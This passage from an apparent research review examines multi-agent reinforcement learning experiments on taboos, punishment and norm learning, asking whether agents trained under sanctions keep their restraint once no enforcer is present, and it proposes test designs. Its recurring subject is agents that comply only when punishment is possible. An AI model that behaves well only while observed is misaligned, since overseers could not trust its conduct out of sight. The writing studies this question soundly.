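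There is some further evidence that early enforcement led to later compliance. Among populations with only the poison taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth (r = −0.79). Among populations with both taboos, the correlation was weaker and not significant (r = −0.39, p = 0.15), perhaps because they all punished a lot early on. Köster and colleagues caution that such correlations can mislead, since every agent reacts to the others. Comparing populations with one taboo to those with two gives better evidence, because the experimenters decided which populations got the extra taboo.

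### A forbidden berry in an empty room

To find out what individual agents had learned, Köster and colleagues saved copies of each network at 20 points during training. They switched learning off and put each copy in a small, otherwise empty room, facing either a berry or a marked player. They then counted the steps before the agent ate the berry or zapped the player, up to a limit of 30, and repeated each trial 20 times.

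Agents trained with one taboo learned to avoid the pink berry, and agents trained with two avoided it more strongly. Agents trained without a taboo did not learn to avoid it. The two-taboo agents also learned to avoid the harmless taboo berry, with no other agent in the room. Tests with four ordinary berries showed that the avoidance was specific to the taboo colors.

The harmless berry is a better test of transfer than the poisonous one. An agent that leaves a pink berry alone when no other agents are around may be avoiding a fine, or it may have learned something about poison. The second explanation seems unlikely, because agents without a taboo never learned to avoid the poison, but it is hard to exclude. The harmless berry is worth 4 points and has no ill effects, so if an agent avoids it where nobody can punish, past punishment must be the reason. The agent may have formed a habit or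 a preference, or it may still be acting as though it would be fined.

Research on language models uses arbitrary rules for a similar purpose. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether models can learn 48 "silly" norms from a community's reactions. The researchers adapted some of these norms from instructions, such as a minimum length of 400 words, but did not state them to the model. Because the norms are unlikely to appear in a model's training text, the researchers can attribute compliance to learning rather than prior knowledge. The harmless berry instead rules out a material benefit as the explanation.

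The empty room meets several of the conditions for a clean test, since the enforcers are plainly absent, the agent's weights are frozen, and eating the berry would bring a real gain. But the agents had no chance during training to learn that being alone means being safe. A mark stays until another agent zaps it, so an agent that ate a taboo berry unobserved could still be punished when it next met another agent.

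Agents sometimes had nobody in sight. Each one sees seven squares in every direction, so if agents were scattered at random over the map, a given agent would see no others about 7% of the time. Eating the berry at those moments was no safer, because the mark lasted beyond them. An agent that had learned only to avoid fines would therefore leave the berry alone in the empty room too. The restraint transferred to a place without enforcers, but we can't tell from this result whether agents had internalized it or were deterred by an outdated estimate of p.

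The short trials make the two even harder to separate. An agent that never takes the berry won't find out that no zap follows, and 30 steps leave it little time to change its behavior.

One remedy would be to let agents spend some training episodes alone so that they could learn that solitude is safe, but these episodes would also reward them for eating the taboo berry when alone, which is the behavior being tested. Using two harmless taboos could avoid this problem. For example, blue and orange berries would both be taboo when the group is together, but only blue ones would grow in the solitary episodes. The experimenters would then put a frozen agent alone with an orange berry. If it had learned that solitude is safe in general, and held back only for fear of fines, it should eat the orange berry as readily as a blue one. If it ate blue berries but still refused orange ones, its restraint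 would look more like a habit or preference attached to the color, though it might have failed to generalize.

If learning continued with no enforcers, the harmless taboo should wear away, and the taboo on poison might not last much longer. Avoiding pink berries would still be in the agents' interest, but the populations without rules never learned this from the poison alone.

### Who pays the punisher

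Zapping a marked agent earns nearly as much reward as eating four berries. Without that reward, each agent leaves the burden of punishing violators to others, a problem economists call second-order free riding. The same problem arose in the apple game, where self-interested agents learned to stop fining each other.

In the berry game, the environment gives agents a reason to punish by rewarding them for it. The shooter gains 35 points and the target loses 35, but only because the designers tied these amounts to the mark that identifies violators. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where a "law speaker" could declare acts unlawful and ordinary citizens could then take an outlaw's property without punishment. They acknowledge that they supplied a "hefty" reward for punishing and did not show that punishment would arise without it. The designers also chose which berries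 were taboo, whereas agents in some other experiments learn what their group punishes.

Rewarding enforcers for punishment means that a vigilant agent earns more when its neighbors misbehave. It also lets an experimenter remove enforcement by cutting the reward for hitting a marked target to zero, while keeping all eight agents in the game with working beams. Agents with frozen policies would keep firing and lose 20 points per hit. Agents that were still learning should soon stop, but they would look exactly like enforcers to their neighbors.

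Later simulations of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, tested how much the reward for punishing matters. Five learning agents played in pairs, ten rounds at a time, with a chance to punish after every round. Punishing took 10 points from the punisher and 3 from the target. If the target had defected, the punisher got back 7 points in one version, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

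Every type of population learned to cooperate when agents gained reward from punishing defectors, but none did when punishing brought a small loss of 3 points, because the agents never learned to punish. In some of these populations, agents could choose their partners by reputation, and punishing a defector improved an agent's reputation. This indirect reward was not enough to make up for the loss.

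The simulations also compared direct punishment, in which the two players may punish each other, with third-party punishment, in which agents that took no part in the round decide whether to punish. Third-party punishment led to more cooperation than direct punishment, and allowing both led to the most cooperation in the fewest episodes. This would be consistent with deterrence, since a defector then faces two possible punishers instead of one. However, the populations with direct punishment alone earned the most total reward.

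Losses from unjust punishment, meaning the punishment of agents that cooperated, may be part of the reason. Where agents gained from punishing defectors, punishing one reduced the punisher and target's combined score by only 1 point, but punishing a cooperator reduced it by 13. Agents could not avoid this mistake entirely, because even at the end of training they made 20% of their punishment decisions at random. If half of those random decisions were to punish, an agent would punish about one cooperator in ten when it had the opportunity, however well it had learned. The more a population cooperates, the more of these random punishments fall on cooperators, and a second punisher doubles their number. People also punish cooperators, sometimes deliberately.

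### How a harmless rule shows whether anyone still enforces

The harmless taboo helped the berry-eating agents by giving enforcers practice. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, had already proposed that harmless rules let members of a group find out, at little risk to themselves, whether enough others are still willing to punish.

In their model, two members of a 100-agent group, a potential victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who may break a rule. The outsider complies if the bystander is the kind of agent that punishes, and breaks the rule otherwise. If the rule is important, the victim gains 1 point when the outsider complies and loses 1 when it doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change. Silly encounters are added to the important ones, so if 90% of encounters are silly, a member sees ten bystanders for every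 important encounter.

Belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members punish, but members don't know the true share. Each estimates it as α/(α + β). The two values start at levels that reflect the member's prior belief, then α increases by 1 for each punisher it meets and β by 1 for each non-punisher. An agent can leave at any time for a payoff of zero. After leaving, it learns nothing more about the group, so it has no reason to return.

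Suppose 60% of members punish, but something has shaken their confidence, so α starts at 1.2 and β at 0.8. The initial estimate of 0.6 is correct, but it carries only as much weight as two observations. A single meeting with a non-punisher lowers it to 0.4. If agents left as soon as their estimate fell below one half, 40% would leave after one encounter. If they could observe ten bystanders first, only about 17% would see too few punishers to stay. The agents in the model are more patient because they consider what they might learn by staying, but more observations help them in the same way.

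Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated 1,000 groups in each setting. When confidence had fallen for no good reason and punishing put little burden on the punisher, about 75% of groups in which 90% of encounters involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before stabilizing, if they survived at all. When the share of punishers really had dropped to 40%, low enough that members would be better off leaving, groups with many silly rules broke up after only a few steps, considerably sooner than groups with few.

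Punishers provide this information by giving up a fraction of a point in every encounter to signal that they will punish. When 60% of a group's members are punishers, an important encounter is worth 0.2 points to the victim, or an average of 0.1 to each member, since each is the victim half the time. If signaling takes 0.02 points per encounter, a punisher in a group without silly rules gains a net 0.08 points per encounter. In a group where 90% of encounters are silly, it loses 0.2 points by signaling for every 0.1 it gains. In the simulations, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly when signaling took 0.02 points per encounter, even when their members had started with well-founded confidence.

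The outsiders in this model know at once whether a bystander will punish, so deterrence alone makes them comply. Agents in the berry game have to learn this from experience, and their estimate of p can stay high long after the enforcers have stopped punishing. Watching neighbors eat a harmless taboo berry and go unpunished could help them correct that estimate without being poisoned or fined. An agent restrained only by deterrence would then probably start breaking the important rules sooner too.

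## Agents that learn what the group punishes

The designers of the berry game chose the taboo and rewarded agents for enforcing it. In a 2023 paper in *Collective Intelligence*, Vinitsky and colleagues left the choice of rule to the agents. Each agent learns from a public record what its group punishes, and earns a bonus for punishing the same things. Groups of these agents cooperated more. But the bonus itself gives an agent no reason to follow the rule, only to enforce it. The gains in cooperation disappeared when agents kept revising their idea of the rule.

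### A public record of zaps

An agent has a chance to sanction whenever another agent is within range of its beam. Firing counts as disapproval of that agent, and doing anything else counts as approval. Every agent can read a shared record of who had the chance to fire at whom, what the potential shooter saw, and whether it fired. The record contains no rewards or policies, because Vinitsky and colleagues have in mind settings such as a road shared by competing companies' self-driving cars, where the cars can honk at each other but the companies would not share such data.

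Each agent uses the record to train its own classifier, a neural network that estimates from a single image whether the group would disapprove of the neighbor in view. A training batch contains 32 zaps and 1,024 occasions when an agent could have zapped but didn't, and the two sets carry equal total weight. An estimate above 0.5 therefore means that the group zaps neighbors who look like this more often than average, not that it will probably zap this one.

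Suppose agents meet gray and red neighbors equally often, and zap the gray ones 3% of the time and the red ones 1% of the time. An ideal classifier would give about 0.60 for gray and 0.33 for red. It would label gray neighbors as disapproved of, although the group leaves them alone 97% of the time. Early in training, agents zap partly at random and partly to compete for food, so a small difference can arise by chance. The difference grows once agents start to punish in line with their classifiers, which Vinitsky and colleagues call a bandwagon effect.

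### A bonus for punishing with the group

The bonus is a pseudoreward that depends on the agent's own classifier:

- +α for zapping a neighbor when the classifier predicts disapproval
- −β for zapping a neighbor when it predicts approval
- 0 for not zapping

In one of the two games, α is 0.2, β is 0.4, and a berry is worth 1 or 2 points. In the other, α is 1, β is 2, and an apple is worth 1 point. The bonus deals with second-order free riding without a designer specifying which behavior deserves punishment.

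The pseudoreward gives agents a motive to punish others, but not to comply themselves. An agent that eats all day and does no work loses no pseudoreward. If it learns to work, it does so because others zap it when it doesn't. The public record trains only the classifier, which judges neighbors. So an agent learns what to punish from zaps aimed at anyone, but it learns how to behave only from its own rewards and penalties.

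An agent with no neighbor in range can't earn or lose any pseudoreward, so the pseudoreward would not restrain it. Vinitsky and colleagues did not test their trained agents without enforcers.

### Two games about shared work

Punishment in both games applies more naturally to eating without working than to overharvesting. In Allelopathic Harvest, 16 agents share 384 berry sites, which they can replant as red, green or blue. The chance of a new berry at a site is 0.0000025 per step times the number of sites that share its color, so berries grow faster when more sites have the same color. Half the agents get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, and the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other.

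The table gives each agent's reward over 1,000 steps if agents eat the berries as soon as they grow and share them equally.

| Field | Berries per agent | Reward, red-preferring agent | Reward, green-preferring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal thirds | 7.7 | 10 | 10 |
| All red | 23 | 46 | 23 |
| All green | 23 | 23 | 46 |
| All blue | 23 | 23 | 23 |

A field of any single color produces more berries than an even mixture, but it is hard to reach. Starting from equal thirds, replanting one green site as red raises the whole group's output by 0.000005 berries per step. Replanting the last green site in an otherwise red field raises it by 0.0019, nearly 400 times as much. Early planters therefore achieve almost nothing unless others plant the same color, which Vinitsky and colleagues call the start-up problem. Even after the last replanting, the planter would wait more than 8,000 steps for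 its share of the increase to add up to one berry, so agents do better by eating while others plant.

The other game, Clean Up with a start-up problem, has a river with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow faster the more one kind outnumbers the other, so cleaning both equally is no better than cleaning neither. The agents have to settle on one kind, and enough of them have to stop eating apples to clean it.

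An agent takes on the color of the berry it last planted or the pollution it last cleaned, and turns gray after eating for a while without working. In Clean Up it can eat 20 apples before turning gray, so cleaning once for every 20 apples is enough to avoid looking like a free rider. In an earlier version of Allelopathic Harvest, agents in a nearly uniform field had little left to plant, so they turned gray and looked like free riders. They learned to avoid this by rapidly recoloring berries, whether or not the planting did any good, and the designers changed the rules to stop them.

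A first zap freezes the target for 25 steps and marks it. A second zap while the mark lasts removes the target for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points. The mark fades after 50 steps without a zap.

### As many zaps, better aimed

Vinitsky and colleagues ran Allelopathic Harvest 20 times and Clean Up 10 times, and compared the results with those of groups of ordinary learners. In Allelopathic Harvest, the leading color came to cover more than half the sites on average. In Clean Up, agents concentrated on one kind of pollution. Total returns rose in both games, even after subtracting the penalties for being zapped and leaving out the pseudoreward.

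The bonus changed whom the agents zapped, but it didn't make them fight less. Compared with the ordinary groups, they zapped about as often in Allelopathic Harvest and more often in Clean Up. In Allelopathic Harvest, the bonus widened the gap between an agent's chance of being zapped while gray and its chance while wearing the dominant color. It did the same for agents planting the second most common color. In the deterrence condition, (p − q) × s > g, the bonus there raised p − q without raising total punishment. This is much better evidence of deterrence than the recovery in the original apple game, where zapping mainly reduced the number of harvesters.

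Some groups settled on blue, which no agent prefers. Switching from blue to red would double the reward of half the group and leave the other half no worse off, as the table shows. But if early agents happen to plant blue and zap those that don't, the classifiers learn to label planting blue as approved, and the group punishes agents that plant red. Stable enforcement therefore doesn't show that a group has found a good rule, although a group that settles on blue is still far better off than one with an even mixture.

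### When the violations stop

In these runs, Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifiers after 100 million steps in Allelopathic Harvest and 50 million in Clean Up, while the agents' policies kept learning. To find out which parts of the design mattered, they changed one part at a time in Clean Up and ran each variant ten times.

Agents that learned only from the sanctions they saw themselves did better than ordinary learners, but not as well as agents with the full public record. Setting both α and β to 0.9, slightly less than the value of an apple, reduced returns a little. An agent could then profit from zapping an approved neighbor if that gained it one more apple.

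Letting the classifiers keep learning did far more damage. Returns rose sharply early in training, then fell quickly. Vinitsky and colleagues could not establish why, but they offer two explanations.

One problem is catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses something it learned because its training data no longer contain examples of it. Once punishment has suppressed free riding, there are few gray agents left to zap. The classifiers no longer get examples of agents disapproving of gray agents, so they lose the pattern. Agents then stop earning a bonus for zapping free riders, and free riding returns.

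The other is that agents keep zapping cooperative neighbors by accident as they explore, and the classifiers learn from these accidents that the group disapproves of cooperation. The way the classifiers weight their examples makes this quite plausible. If every agent is the same color, zapped neighbors look just like the rest, and the ideal estimate for all of them is 0.5. That is also the threshold for the bonus, so small fluctuations in the estimate would determine whether agents get the bonus for zapping cooperators.

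To help separate the explanations, the experimenters could save images of gray and cooperative agents and show them to the classifiers throughout training. If the classifiers are forgetting, their estimates for gray agents should fall. Accidental zaps should raise the estimates for cooperators, and both effects could occur at once.

If the agents' restraint failed because of forgetting, then punishment had worked well enough that enforcement lapsed. The agents were still learning, so the deterrent effect should have worn off after that, but returns alone don't show that this happened.

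This kind of restraint lasts only if violations keep occurring or agents have some way to remember old ones. Freezing the classifier preserves the rule, but then the agents can't revise it if the group's needs change, and their behavior may still drift. In one Allelopathic Harvest run, the group fell back into complete free riding late in training. Another remedy would be to keep training the classifiers on old entries in the public record. Taboos on harmless acts, which give enforcers practice, would probably help less, because training a classifier on punishments for one act doesn't preserve what it learned about another.

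Experimenters face the same shortage of examples when they test whether agents can learn a norm. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts language models into simulated communities with hidden rules and includes at least one rule-breaker in every learning episode, so that the newcomer has an example to learn from.

### Inferring the rule from compliance

Agents can also learn a rule by watching others follow it. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, each agent starts with a list of 68 possible rules, such as "don't take an apple with fewer than three others around it" or "clean the river when it is more than 30% dirty". It gives each rule a 5% probability, assumes that everyone else knows and follows the same rules, and updates by Bayes' rule:

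odds after = odds before × P(what others did | the rule holds) / P(what others did | it doesn't).

Suppose a neighbor is twice as likely to walk past an isolated apple if a rule protects such apples. The odds that the rule exists start at 1 to 19 and double each time an agent sees a neighbor do this. After nine such observations, the probability passes 95%, the level at which agents in the main learning experiment begin to comply.

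The experiments involve no sanctions. Agents have a motive to comply because the designers deduct 1 point when an agent breaks a prohibition it believes in. An apple is also worth 1 point and each action subtracts 0.01, so taking a forbidden apple gives a slightly negative net reward. The designers have thus built internalized restraint into the agents, but a large enough reward can outweigh it, and an agent built this way should take a forbidden apple worth 2 points. The experiments test whether agents know the rules, since their willingness to follow them is fixed.

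A newcomer joined three experienced agents that followed five rules. It learned most of the rules within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms by trial and error need millions. The exception was a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner. The farmer often failed to catch up with the cleaner, and the newcomer tended to conclude that no such duty existed.

The newcomer also learned rules that nobody was following. By the end it had learned 83% of the real rules, but only 32% of the rules it believed in were real. Some of the false rules overlapped with real ones, and others came from coincidence. For example, the cleaners kept the river from getting very dirty, so newcomers inferred that moving was forbidden when the river was more than 55% dirty. An agent like this may avoid actions that nobody in the group considers forbidden.

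To see whether rules survive turnover, the researchers gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a novice. The prohibition on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps. Obligations did not reliably survive even with lifespans of 600 steps, and the group forgot all of its original ones. Many obligations applied to only one role, so a novice often had just one other agent to learn from. Agents in this experiment also reconsidered every ten steps which rules to follow and could abandon an obligation halfway through, which left others with even less to observe.

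The two designs therefore forget norms under nearly opposite conditions. A classifier trained on sanctions runs short of examples when everyone complies. An agent that learns from compliance gets new evidence for a prohibition each time a neighbor passes up a tempting apple, but it can forget a duty that others rarely have occasion to perform.

The update rule also suggests how these agents would behave in situations that the experiments did not include. Alone, an agent should keep complying even without enforcers, because it would see no evidence for or against a rule. Among neighbors that ignored the rule, it would lower its estimate and eventually stop complying, even though nobody had ever punished anyone, because its restraint depends on believing that others hold back too.

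### Good conduct where nobody objects

In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) give sanctions a broader role. They model a person as something like a language model that continues a pattern by answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?" What counts as appropriate depends on the place, the culture and the person's role. In their account, a norm is behavior that a large group of strangers conventionally encourages, or whose opposite the group conventionally discourages.

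On this view, a sanction is any expression of approval or disapproval, including gossip that never reaches its target. Its main effect is that everyone else learns what the group expects. Formally, an actor is sensitive to a sanction if remembering that somebody received it for an act makes the actor less likely to do the same. Vinitsky and colleagues' agents lack this link. They learn whom to punish when a neighbor is zapped, but the zap gives them no direct reason to change their own conduct.

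In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) contrast their theory with reward-based models, including Vinitsky and colleagues'. They accept that incentives affect behavior, but object that such models depend on numbers the modeler has to choose, and that small changes to those numbers can reverse the result. The berry game's 11% threshold is a fair example of this dependence, since it follows entirely from payoffs the designers chose.

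Language models have trouble learning from sanctions on others. Li and colleagues gave each model 200 steps in a setting such as a café, with an arbitrary rule about something like which door to use or how to line up. A red X publicly marked each violation. The model then took its final written guess about the rule into new episodes, where the best model completed its task without breaking the rule 55.3% of the time. The models, which included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, sometimes corrected themselves after their own violations but made poor use of sanctions on others. These results count against assuming that a language model will pick up a community's norms by watching, though they don't refute a theory about people, who may be much better at it.

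A more basic objection is that a theory that bases norms on sanctions gives little assurance about how actors will behave where there are no sanctions. If good conduct depends on context, that context may include whether anyone is around to object. An actor could ask what someone like it does in this situation and correctly conclude that people take what they want when nobody is watching.

Leibo and colleagues reply by distinguishing explicit norms, such as laws, which people can state and have to call to mind, from implicit ones, which have become part of how a person responds. People may at first obey a new law only near potential enforcers. After enough repetition, the law may become an implicit norm that they follow in private too. One of the paper's examples, borrowed from the philosopher Peter Railton, is a guest who leaves a friend's diaries unread "without a thought", although she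 is unlikely to be caught.

The difficulty is explaining how public obedience becomes private obedience. Someone who obeys near enforcers and reverts when alone is practicing both behaviors, so a system that learns to continue patterns should learn to obey only when enforcers are near. That condition might drop out as the brain compresses what it has learned, or because people spend far more time in company than alone, but the paper offers no experiment showing this. It also notes that people often forget explicit norms they don't practice, so a law that rarely comes up may never become implicit.

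Leibo and colleagues consider AI systems that keep learning from their users' approval and disapproval after release, so that their conduct can follow changing norms. Such a system could not freeze its idea of the rules, as Vinitsky and colleagues did, and would have to avoid forgetting a rule once violations became rare. Leibo and colleagues also warn that if machines learned their norms mostly from each other and humans had no way to sanction them, those norms could become "untethered from human values".

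## Melting Pot tests with co-players who never punish

Melting Pot, the test suite that Agapiou and colleagues expanded in 2022, puts trained agents in an orchard with bots that never zap anyone. This setup doesn't cleanly test whether restraint lasts without enforcers, because the agents under test can still zap each other, and they score better if they drive the bots away. The selfish agents also showed little restraint in the first place.

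### Training with one group, testing with another

A substrate is the physical part of a game: its map, objects and rules. Researchers can train agents on a substrate by any method and for any length of time. They then test the agents in scenarios, which combine the substrate with bots that the agents have never encountered. Agapiou and colleagues call the agents under test the focal population and the bots the background population. The focal agents' networks stay fixed during the test.

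In resident mode, focal agents outnumber the bots, and scenarios usually test whether the focal agents keep cooperating when a few of the other players are unfamiliar bots. In visitor mode, the bots are the majority, and many scenarios test whether a focal agent can adopt their conventions without retraining.

The main score is the focal per-capita return,

(R₁ + … + R_m) / m,

where R₁ to R_m are the total rewards of the m focal agents. If five focal agents collect 20 apples each and two bots collect 80 each, the score is 20. It would also be 20 if the bots had collected nothing.

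### How the bots became pacifists

Commons Harvest is Melting Pot's version of the apple game. Its Open map has no rooms to defend. On the Closed map, apples grow in rooms with one entrance, which a single agent can guard. On the Partnership map, a room has two entrances, so two agents have to guard it together.

| Scenario | Focal agents | Bots | Do the bots zap? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open 0 | 5 | 2 | Yes |
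| Open 1 | 5 | 2 | No |
| Closed 0 | 2 | A majority | No |
| Partnership 4 | 2 | 5 | No |

All these bots overharvest. In training, a pseudoreward penalized the pacifists each time they chose to zap, but they still earned reward for apples, so they learned to pick as greedily as other selfish agents. The zapping bots in Open 0 had no pseudoreward, but they trained alongside others that earned extra reward for zapping, and became quick to fire and hard to hit.

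The designers used a similar method to make reliable partners for the Partnership map, penalizing bots for stepping on invisible tiles along the middle of each room (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021, *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*). The bots learned not to cross this line, so each harvested only its own side and guarded one entrance. They still don't cross it in the tests, where there is no such penalty.

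The bot's trained restraint continued after the penalty was removed, but this is weak evidence of internalization. A bot can't see whether a crossing will be penalized, so one that had learned only to avoid the penalty would also stay on its side. The environment also penalized every crossing during training, whereas other agents punish much less reliably.

### The baseline scores

Agapiou and colleagues tested three learning algorithms: ACB and V-MPO, which are general-purpose, and OPRE, which its designers built for multi-agent games. They trained each agent for a billion steps and repeated the training three times on each substrate. They plot the pacifist scenario scores as learning curves but don't tabulate them. Averaged over the whole suite, ACB did best, followed by V-MPO and OPRE. On the Open and Partnership maps, the best results came from prosocial agents, which trained on the group's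 average reward instead of their own.

The 2021 version of Melting Pot has a table of raw scores. Its Commons Harvest games had 16 players, and its Open scenarios used zapping bots rather than pacifists. A3C is an earlier version of ACB.

| Group on the Open map | Selfish A3C | Selfish OPRE | Selfish V-MPO | Prosocial agents | Random agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focal agents only | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 51.2–65.7 | 30.0 |
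| 14 focal agents, 2 zapping bots | 16.1 | 16.1 | 16.2 | 16.4–24.5 | 10.1 |
| 10 focal agents, 6 zapping bots | 16.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 | 5.5–13.4 | 2.3 |

After a billion steps with a working beam, the selfish agents collected about half as many apples as agents that moved at random. They were in the same state as Perolat and colleagues' agents during the collapse, but they did not recover. Their scores barely changed when strangers joined, as would be expected if every agent was already stripping the trees as fast as it could. A transfer test on these agents would be pointless, because they had not learned restraint from punishment.

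The prosocial agents conserved apples among themselves because they shared rewards, not to avoid being zapped. Two zapping bots among 16 players cut the prosocial agents' scores by more than half. The scores alone don't show why, but the prosocial agents may have kept sparing apples that the bots then ate, spent much of the episode out of the game, or started grabbing too.

On the Closed map, selfish V-MPO agents averaged 99.4 apples with their training partners and 81.2 when four of them joined twelve zapping bots. As in the original game, agents that can guard a territory have their own reason to conserve it.

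Recent papers use these games for other purposes. In the workshop volume *ToM4AI 2025* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2025), Vargas and colleagues report that agents with a second network monitoring the first earned 20.6 on the Closed map and 28.7 on the Partnership map after 1.5 million training steps, compared with 32.8 and 31.9 for ACB. These are training rewards, so they don't show how the agents would treat unfamiliar pacifists. *Beyond the high score* (2025) relates the normalized scores of 26 competition entries, over 51 scenarios, to 16 demands that a scenario can make on an agent. This may help explain why an entry does well, but the analysis relies on the same scores.

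*Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) trains agents on the Open map. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) changes the goal of the Partnership game so that each of four agents has to collect at least one apple and never get zapped. The first apple earns 1 point, and a zap cancels that point and prevents any further apple reward. Agents therefore have to avoid punishment, but overharvesting no longer matters because a second apple is worth nothing.

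### What a high score can hide

In Open 1, only two of each focal agent's six co-players are pacifists. The other four are focal agents that have working beams and may regularly use them. An agent that holds back only to avoid punishment would still have good reason to do so. Partnership 4 comes closer to removing enforcement, because each focal agent has only one co-player with a working beam, its partner, and the other five are pacifists.

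The intended solution makes the scores harder to interpret. Agapiou and colleagues expect successful focal agents to harvest sustainably and zap bots that get too close to a patch. In the rooms, the focal agents should keep the pacifists out altogether, which is easier because pacifists don't fire back. The test therefore rewards focal agents for punishing bots that never punish them. A group could score very well because its members enforce well, even if each of them spares apples only to avoid being punished by the others.

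An agent with internalized restraint could do badly if it leaves the last apple in each patch but doesn't zap the bots that eat it. It would lose both the apple and the later harvest, whereas a greedy agent would at least get the apple. The greedy agent would then score higher, as it did when six zapping bots joined ten focal agents on the 2021 Open map.

The average also doesn't show how many apples each agent collected. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), the Commons Harvest group with the highest total in the comparison collected 657 apples, but one agent took about 560 of them. A high total therefore isn't evidence that the agents had learned to hold back.

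Leibo and colleagues also propose measuring the bots' average return and how equally the bots share it. These measures would reveal some of the harm focal agents do to others. The bots' return would fall if focal agents zapped the pacifists away from every patch, but it would also fall if the focal agents ate all the apples first. Neither measure records whether an agent passed up the last apple in a patch.

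Comparing the same frozen agents in Open 0 and Open 1 would be more informative, since the main difference is whether the bots zap. But hits in Open 0 also remove harvesters from play, and bots from separate training runs may pick at different speeds. An experimenter would have to control for both before attributing a difference to the threat of punishment.

### Claiming walls

In Territory, agents compete for walls, which they claim by painting them in their own color. A wall brings no reward until the paint dries, which takes 25 steps. From then on, it gives its owner a reward of 1 with a probability of 0.01 per step, so a wall claimed with 500 steps left is worth 4.75 points on average. Walls are therefore more like a means to reward than apples are, although holding a wall still produces reward directly.

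Zapping a wall twice destroys it permanently, and zapping an agent twice removes it for the rest of the episode and frees all its walls. An agent that owns 20 dry walls would lose about 100 points if it were removed with 500 steps left. Ignoring discounting, painting over one of a neighbor's walls therefore loses points on average if it raises the chance of removal by more than about 5 percentage points. The enforcer also has an incentive to remove a neighbor, because doing so frees 20 walls for others to claim.

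In Territory: Rooms, nine agents start in separate rooms that suggest a peaceful division. Selfish A3C agents in the 2021 tests averaged 236.3 points with their training partners, but 27.3 when one of them joined eight aggressive bots. An agent trained directly on that scenario earned 273.4. Leibo and colleagues note that the best approach in this scenario is often to wait for the bots to fight, then claim the walls of those removed.

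The 2022 version adds a scenario with eight bots that do nothing, so they never punish, defend themselves or claim anything. Agapiou and colleagues designed it to test whether an agent takes the opportunity, so an agent that grabs most of the map gets a high score. An agent would do badly if it had learned to stay in its room to avoid conflict with its neighbors and still stayed there. It would also do badly if it didn't detect that its neighbors were idle or had never learned to explore beyond its room. The scenario poses no dilemma, because the bots lose nothing when someone else claims walls they never use.

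A scenario in Territory: Inside Out, where five agents start around a maze of walls, is a better starting point. One focal agent joins four bots that claim moderate territories and mostly tolerate their neighbors, although they sometimes fight back when attacked. An experimenter could replace them with bots that never fight back, count how many of their walls the agent takes, then repeat the test with bots that do. To find out whether the agent claims walls only for the reward, the experimenter could also mark some walls as no longer giving any and see whether it keeps claiming them. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* turns Territory into a two-player race in which only the first claim counts, so agents have no reason to accumulate land.

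### Language models in the orchard

In *Can LLM-Augmented autonomous agents cooperate?*, Mosquera, Pinzón and colleagues (2024) put three language-model agents in a text version of Commons Harvest with six apple trees. GPT-4 chose the actions and GPT-3.5 handled most of the other tasks, such as planning. The agents knew that a tree would stop producing if they picked all its apples. They could immobilize each other, which took the target out of the game for five steps.

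Agents told to cooperate earned the least, and agents given no personality instructions earned the most. Mosquera and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to attacks. The cooperative agents rarely attacked, even when attacking might have protected a tree.

The experimenters also measured how often an agent moved toward a tree's last apple when that was the apple nearest the agent. The proportion was similar whether they had told the agents to be cooperative, selfish or neither. The measure includes apples outside an agent's field of view, but it reflects individual restraint better than total reward does.

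In another condition, the experimenters told everyone that an agent called Pedro was selfish and would endanger the trees. The other two agents aimed 86% of their attacks at Pedro. Each had only two possible targets, so choosing at random would have sent about half of the attacks his way. The punishment was fairly well aimed, but the experimenters had identified the offender in advance.

Two of the agents also played against two zapping bots from Open 0. The bots earned more and attacked almost five times as often, though less accurately. The paper is inconsistent about which side took more of the last apples. These models are old, but in 2026 Guo, Fang and colleagues found that much stronger models still ran out of apples. Neither study trained the models under punishment and then removed it, so neither tests whether behavior learned under punishment lasts without it.

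### A direct test of transfer

An experimenter would first need agents that had learned to spare apples because they were punished. A group with one enforcer that dislikes earning less than the others, as in Hughes and colleagues' experiment, would be a better choice than selfish agents on the Open map, which don't qualify. The experimenter could train ten such groups of seven with a beam that fines its targets, and another ten on the same map without a beam. Fines, unlike removal, would keep the number of active harvesters constant. Only the other six agents in each group would take the test, because the enforcer has reasons besides punishment to care about the harvest.

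The experimenter would then freeze the agents and put each one among six scripted neighbors. These neighbors would pick apples at a fixed pace in every condition and never take the last apple in a patch, so the agent could still save the patch by leaving that apple.

Each agent would face three conditions:

- The beam works, and the neighbors fine the agent for taking a last apple.
- The beam is disabled, but everything looks the same.
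- The beam is disabled, and the neighbors' white color shows it.

An agent that had never seen white neighbors would not know what the color signals. Both sets of groups should therefore spend some training episodes harvesting pears instead of apples, with white neighbors. In the groups with a beam, the beam would always be disabled when the neighbors were white. Before testing with apples, the experimenter should check that these agents spare the last pear when the beam works and take it when the neighbors are white. Otherwise, the agents might show restraint with apples only because they had not learned the signal.

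Taking the last apple must also bring a real gain. Melting Pot's apples grow back more slowly than the original game's. The chance of an apple regrowing at a given spot each step is 0.001 with one apple nearby, 0.005 with two and 0.025 with three or more. In an isolated patch of five trees in a plus shape with one apple left, a second would take 250 steps on average to grow, and a third another 67. After that, the patch would yield one surplus apple every 20 steps.

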